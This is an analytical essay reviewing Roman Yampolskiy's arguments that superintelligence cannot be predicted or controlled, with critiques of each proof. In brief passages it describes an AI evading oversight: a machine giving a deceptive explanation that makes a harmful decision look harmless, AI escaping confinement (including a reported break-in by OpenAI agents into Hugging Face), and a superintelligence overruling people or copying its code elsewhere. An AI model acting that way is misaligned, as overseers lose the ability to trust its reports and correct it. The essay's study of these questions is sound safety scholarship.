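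Yampolskiy didn't found the field, whoever coined the term. He and Fox wrote that work in the area had already begun, and the earliest example they gave was Diana Gordon's 1998 machine learning conference paper "Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers". They also cited a 1994 paper on applying Asimov's first law to software. The university's other claim, that he was one of the first computer scientists to research AI safety formally, is easier to defend. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* Yampolskiy credited "a few devoted enthusiasts" who had published their work on forums, blogs and personal websites, and argued that it was time for the subject to join mainstream science.

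## What do the main books and papers on AI argue?

In his writing on AI since 2015, Yampolskiy first treated the control of superintelligence as an open problem and later argued that nobody can solve it. He told The Great Simplification (2026) that it "surprisingly took me almost a decade" to reach that conclusion, which he now regards as common sense.

*Artificial Superintelligence: A Futuristic Approach* (2015) treats AI safety as a field that researchers still had to build. It combines his earlier proposals for confinement and safety engineering with chapters on what kinds of minds are possible and which problems need general intelligence.

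A problem is AI-complete if any machine that solves it could solve every other problem in AI. The term is modeled on an idea from the theory of computing, where a problem is complete for a class if a method for solving it would also solve everything else in the class. Yampolskiy's first example is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the judge may ask about anything, including a chess position or a legal dispute, a machine that always passes has to be able to handle both.

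In principle, a machine could pass the Turing test by looking up stored replies. Yampolskiy told the Future of Life Institute in 2018 that this would take an infinite table, since a judge who understands AI can keep inventing new situations. He admitted that the term was "somewhat fuzzy". The Turing test is an awkward example, because a machine also has to imitate human mistakes to pass it. The idea still matters for safety because it implies that a product whose purpose seems modest, such as holding a convincing conversation, may need general intelligence and bring all its dangers.

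In the same interview, given the year he published the edited volume *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, he discussed how anyone could show that AI can be controlled. He said a mathematical proof would be ideal, but it would have to hold while the system learned, rewrote itself and faced deliberate sabotage. Looking for precedents, he said a chess program is controllable because its improvement can be measured with a single number, but two safe programs can become unsafe when combined. He considered people a worse precedent, saying "we are pretty much failing at creating safe humans" after thousands of years of law, ethics and religion.

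From 2019 he published a series of impossibility results, which are arguments or proofs that no amount of effort can achieve something.

### Can anyone predict a superintelligence?

*Unpredictability of AI* (2019) argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its goals. A person who could accurately predict its every decision could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no such person can exist.

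*Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, argues that if you knew where IBM's chess program Deep Blue would move in every position, you could play chess at least as well as it does.

But predicting a choice doesn't always require the ability to find it. Arbital adds the condition that the predictor has no machine to help. Somebody with a second copy of Deep Blue can run it on the same position and read off the move without being any good at chess. Scott Aaronson (2013) makes a similar point about free will in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, where he argues that predicting another agent takes only slightly more computing power than the agent has. A machine could also announce its next move. In these cases a person can make the same decisions as the machine only by relying on the machine's intelligence, so it doesn't follow that the person is equally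 intelligent.

Yampolskiy could reply that borrowed intelligence is little help, because a copy of a superintelligence may be as dangerous as the original and an announcement is useful only if the machine is honest. These worries are reasonable, but they are about containment and trust, which the proof doesn't cover.

The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because it means only that any predictor must miss at least one decision. The proof doesn't show how many they would miss or whether those would be dangerous. Yampolskiy concedes in the paper that predictions can still be better than chance. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the machine.

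People can also predict an outcome without predicting the moves. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Stockfish 17, a leading chess program. You probably can't guess how it will play against you, but you can be confident that it will win. Yampolskiy accepts this point and cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. You can find out exactly what some of them will do only by running every step, but their large-scale behavior can still be predictable.

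For controlling a superintelligence, knowing its goal may matter more than knowing its moves. If developers could give it a goal that was good for people, and be sure that it kept the goal, they could expect a good outcome without following each step. This is harder than chess suggests, because the rules of chess forbid harmful shortcuts and nobody minds which pieces the winner sacrifices. Outside chess, almost any goal can be reached in many ways, and Yampolskiy thinks most of them are unsafe. For example, a machine could do terrible harm in the course of curing a disease.

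Unpredictable moves make testing harder. In the 2026 interview, Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that schedules flights. Developers can check it for obvious mistakes, such as a departure after the date when the traveler needs to arrive, but they have no such list of mistakes for a machine that invents new physics. Unpredictability alone doesn't rule out control, though, and the 2019 paper doesn't claim that it does. It concludes that completely safe AI is impossible but that "we can still strive for Safer AI".

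### The case against control

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) goes further and argues that no design for a controlled superintelligence exists. The *Journal of Cyber Security and Mobility* published an 84-page version in 2022. The paper addresses what Yampolskiy considers the likely worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and asks how humanity can "remain safely in control" while benefiting from it. By that standard, a machine that looks after people well but overrules them would fail, and so would one that obeys a malicious user.

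Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might treat a passenger who wants it to stop.

| Kind of control | What the car does | Yampolskiy's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | It takes orders literally, including harmful or contradictory ones |
| Implicit | Pulls over at the first safe place | It trades control against safety and guarantees neither |
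| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop | It trades control against safety and guarantees neither |
| Delegated | Goes to the gym without waiting for an order, because the passenger could use a workout | The machine is in charge |

His proof against explicit control uses the order "Disobey!" If the machine obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it hasn't followed the order, so there is at least one order it can't carry out.

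Yampolskiy's example of delegated control is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He objects that those improved people would no longer be us, so the AI would be carrying out the wishes of a far-future humanity, whose values people today might find unacceptable.

Yampolskiy gives no separate proof for implicit and aligned control. He describes them as compromises between the two extremes and writes, "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." The missing proof is the biggest gap in the argument, because he also says that value alignment is the approach researchers investigate most.

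Much of the paper collects impossibility results from other fields. For example, Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. They relied on Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If somebody had a perfect harm detector, they could take any harmless program, add an instruction to harm people once it stops, and run the detector on the result. This would determine whether the original program stops, which Turing had shown no program can do in every case.

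This result rules out a detector that works on every program, but it may still be possible to show that one carefully designed program is safe. Yampolskiy acknowledges that the result holds "only for arbitrary programs".

He also argues that people cannot check a general AI system for every possible mistake. They can do this for a tic-tac-toe program, which can make only a limited number of mistakes, but a general system faces unlimited situations. Each patch may also add new weaknesses. The system's defenders have to get everything right because an attacker needs to find only one flaw.

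Yampolskiy also argues that a controller would have to be at least as intelligent as the machine it controls, so developers would already need a controlled superintelligence in order to build one. He calls the problem "Controlled-Superintelligence-complete", extending the idea of AI-completeness. But the argument assumes that a controller must be able to do whatever the machine does. Checking a solution, such as a mathematical proof, is often much easier than finding it, so a less intelligent controller might sometimes be enough.

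Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks control is possible, and says that nobody has published even a rigorous argument for it. The complaint is fair, but the lack of a proof doesn't show that control is impossible. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the paper quotes, thought that early failures to solve such a problem are little evidence of how hard it is, unless they produce a proof of impossibility.

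### What the proofs leave open

Some of the most useful criticism comes from a survey that Yampolskiy co-wrote, *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021). It lists several dozen results from mathematics, economics and AI, records whether each has a proof, and marks the proofs of unpredictability and uncontrollability as not rigorous.

Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the "Disobey!" argument covers only explicit control. It would also apply to any sufficiently complex agent, so nobody could control another person, or even themselves. Yet people do control one another well enough for many purposes, so the argument seems to rule out too much. They call for more research on what control means and on whether its other forms are possible. They conclude that perfect guarantees of safety are impossible but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable".

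One of the survey's new results is a reason for caution about such guarantees. The only perfectly correct explanation of a machine's decision is the whole computation that produced it, which is too complex for a person to check. Many simpler explanations fit the same decision, so a dishonest machine can choose one that makes a harmful decision look harmless. This becomes easier the better the machine understands the person checking. Brcic and Yampolskiy only sketch a proof, but the problem is familiar from politics and courtrooms.

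A reader on the forum LessWrong also criticized the gap between the extremes, in response to *Limits to the controllability of AGI*, von Wendt and Ellen's summary of the 2020 paper. The reader agreed that controlling superintelligence is a severe problem, but objected that the arguments depend on unusual meanings of words and don't show that every intermediate kind of control must fail. The objection seems right about the four-way argument. Linda Linsefors, who gave feedback on the summary, thought it highlighted some of the paper's weakest parts and undersold the results from other fields.

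In 2020, Yampolskiy rejected the idea that imperfect control might be good enough, writing that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where humanity's existence is at stake. He has since compared lasting control to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out this argument as numbered premises, using his podcast interview with Lex Fridman. In this argument, a "perpetual safety machine" would be the most complex software ever written and would have to run without bugs for a century or more, which nobody has achieved with any complex software. People can recover from an ordinary security failure, but not from extinction. Mathematical checking can't give complete certainty, especially about a system that changes its own code and can store parts of it elsewhere.

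The comparison with perpetual motion is misleading, however. Physics rules out a perpetual motion machine no matter how skilled its builders are. Most bugs in a control system aren't fatal, and its long-term safety depends on how the chance of a fatal one changes over time. If that chance stays at 1% a year, the system has only about a 5% chance of lasting 300 years. But if it starts at 1% and halves every year, the system has about a 98% chance of never failing fatally. Yampolskiy expects the machine to keep getting more capable while people stay much the same, in which case the risk might well rise. That forecast is plausible, but none of the theorems proves it.

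*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) defines an "AI safety skeptic" as someone who accepts that AI is dangerous but doubts that anyone can make it safe. By then, Yampolskiy fitted this definition himself. Oddly, the paper also lists "AI Can't be Safe" among the objections to worrying about AI risk, presumably because some people treat it as a reason to give up. Yampolskiy doesn't treat it that way. He wrote in 2020 that researchers could make AI safer "in proportion to our efforts" and that the field needed more funding.

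*AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) presents the case as a book, with chapters on each claim in the title and on verification, ownership and accidents. The publisher's announcement, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, gives the practical conclusion that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it. This conclusion only requires control to be unproven, not impossible, so most objections to the proofs don't affect it. The standard is very demanding, though, if no complex software can meet it. *Considerations on the AI Endgame* (2025), which Yampolskiy wrote with Soenke Ziesche, covers the ethics and risks of advanced AI more broadly.

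### Extinction, jobs and a ban

Yampolskiy's public demands have become stricter as his argument has hardened. In 2020, he wanted people to consider "limited moratoriums" and partial bans. In 2023, he signed the open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By September 2026, he was saying on the podcast The Great Simplification that "a pause is not enough" and that the world needs a permanent ban on general superintelligence.

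He also cited a recent break-in as support. During a security test, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Yampolskiy said this showed that his 2012 predictions about AI escaping confinement were "spot on". The break-in is good evidence that confinement is unreliable in practice, but it can't show that every method of control must fail.

On The Great Simplification, the host, Nate Hagens, asked Yampolskiy whether he had changed his 99.9% odds of extinction. Yampolskiy said that the figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence". The show's notes fairly paraphrase this as an impossibility claim. He added that the individual nines don't correspond to properties of any model, and compared the figure to the odds of building a perpetual motion machine.

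Even if control is impossible, a 99.9% chance of extinction doesn't follow, because somebody also has to build the superintelligence and it has to kill everyone. If the chances of those are 95% and 90%, for example, the chance of extinction is 85.5%. Yampolskiy wrote in 2020 that loss of control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", only that people are no longer in charge. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dangers of Superintelligent AI*, he distinguished extinction from "suffering risks", in which everyone wishes they were dead, and from "ikigai risks", in which people lose their sense of meaning because machines do everything better.

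Other researchers' estimates are much less pessimistic. *On Controllability of AI* quotes Baumann, who put the chance of aligning advanced AI with its operators' goals at about 90%, or 80% after allowing for the views of people who disagreed. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. These figures measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable with Yampolskiy's. The main disagreement is probably over whether AI can be controlled at all.

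In 2025, Yampolskiy forecast that AI could automate 99% of jobs by 2030. A year later he was vaguer about timing, saying that human-level agents could do any cognitive job and "eventually all physical labor". Much work is physical, so the 2030 forecast requires robots to improve very quickly. Employers may also adopt machines more slowly than developers build them. Yampolskiy counts mass automation among the best outcomes because people would still be alive, and he points to retirees as evidence that they could enjoy life without work.

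His favorite example of the narrow tools he wants instead is a model that only predicts how proteins fold. In 2020 he suggested combining many powerful but narrow AIs, which together might act like a general one. That idea is hard to reconcile with his 2018 warning that joining safe systems can make them unsafe. His newer proposal avoids the problem by having a human use each tool.

It is still hard to say where narrow AI ends. A program that only predicts how proteins fold is clearly narrow, but a system that could cure a disease by itself might not be. It would have to read the research, design experiments and respond to unexpected results, which could take general intelligence by the reasoning behind AI-completeness.
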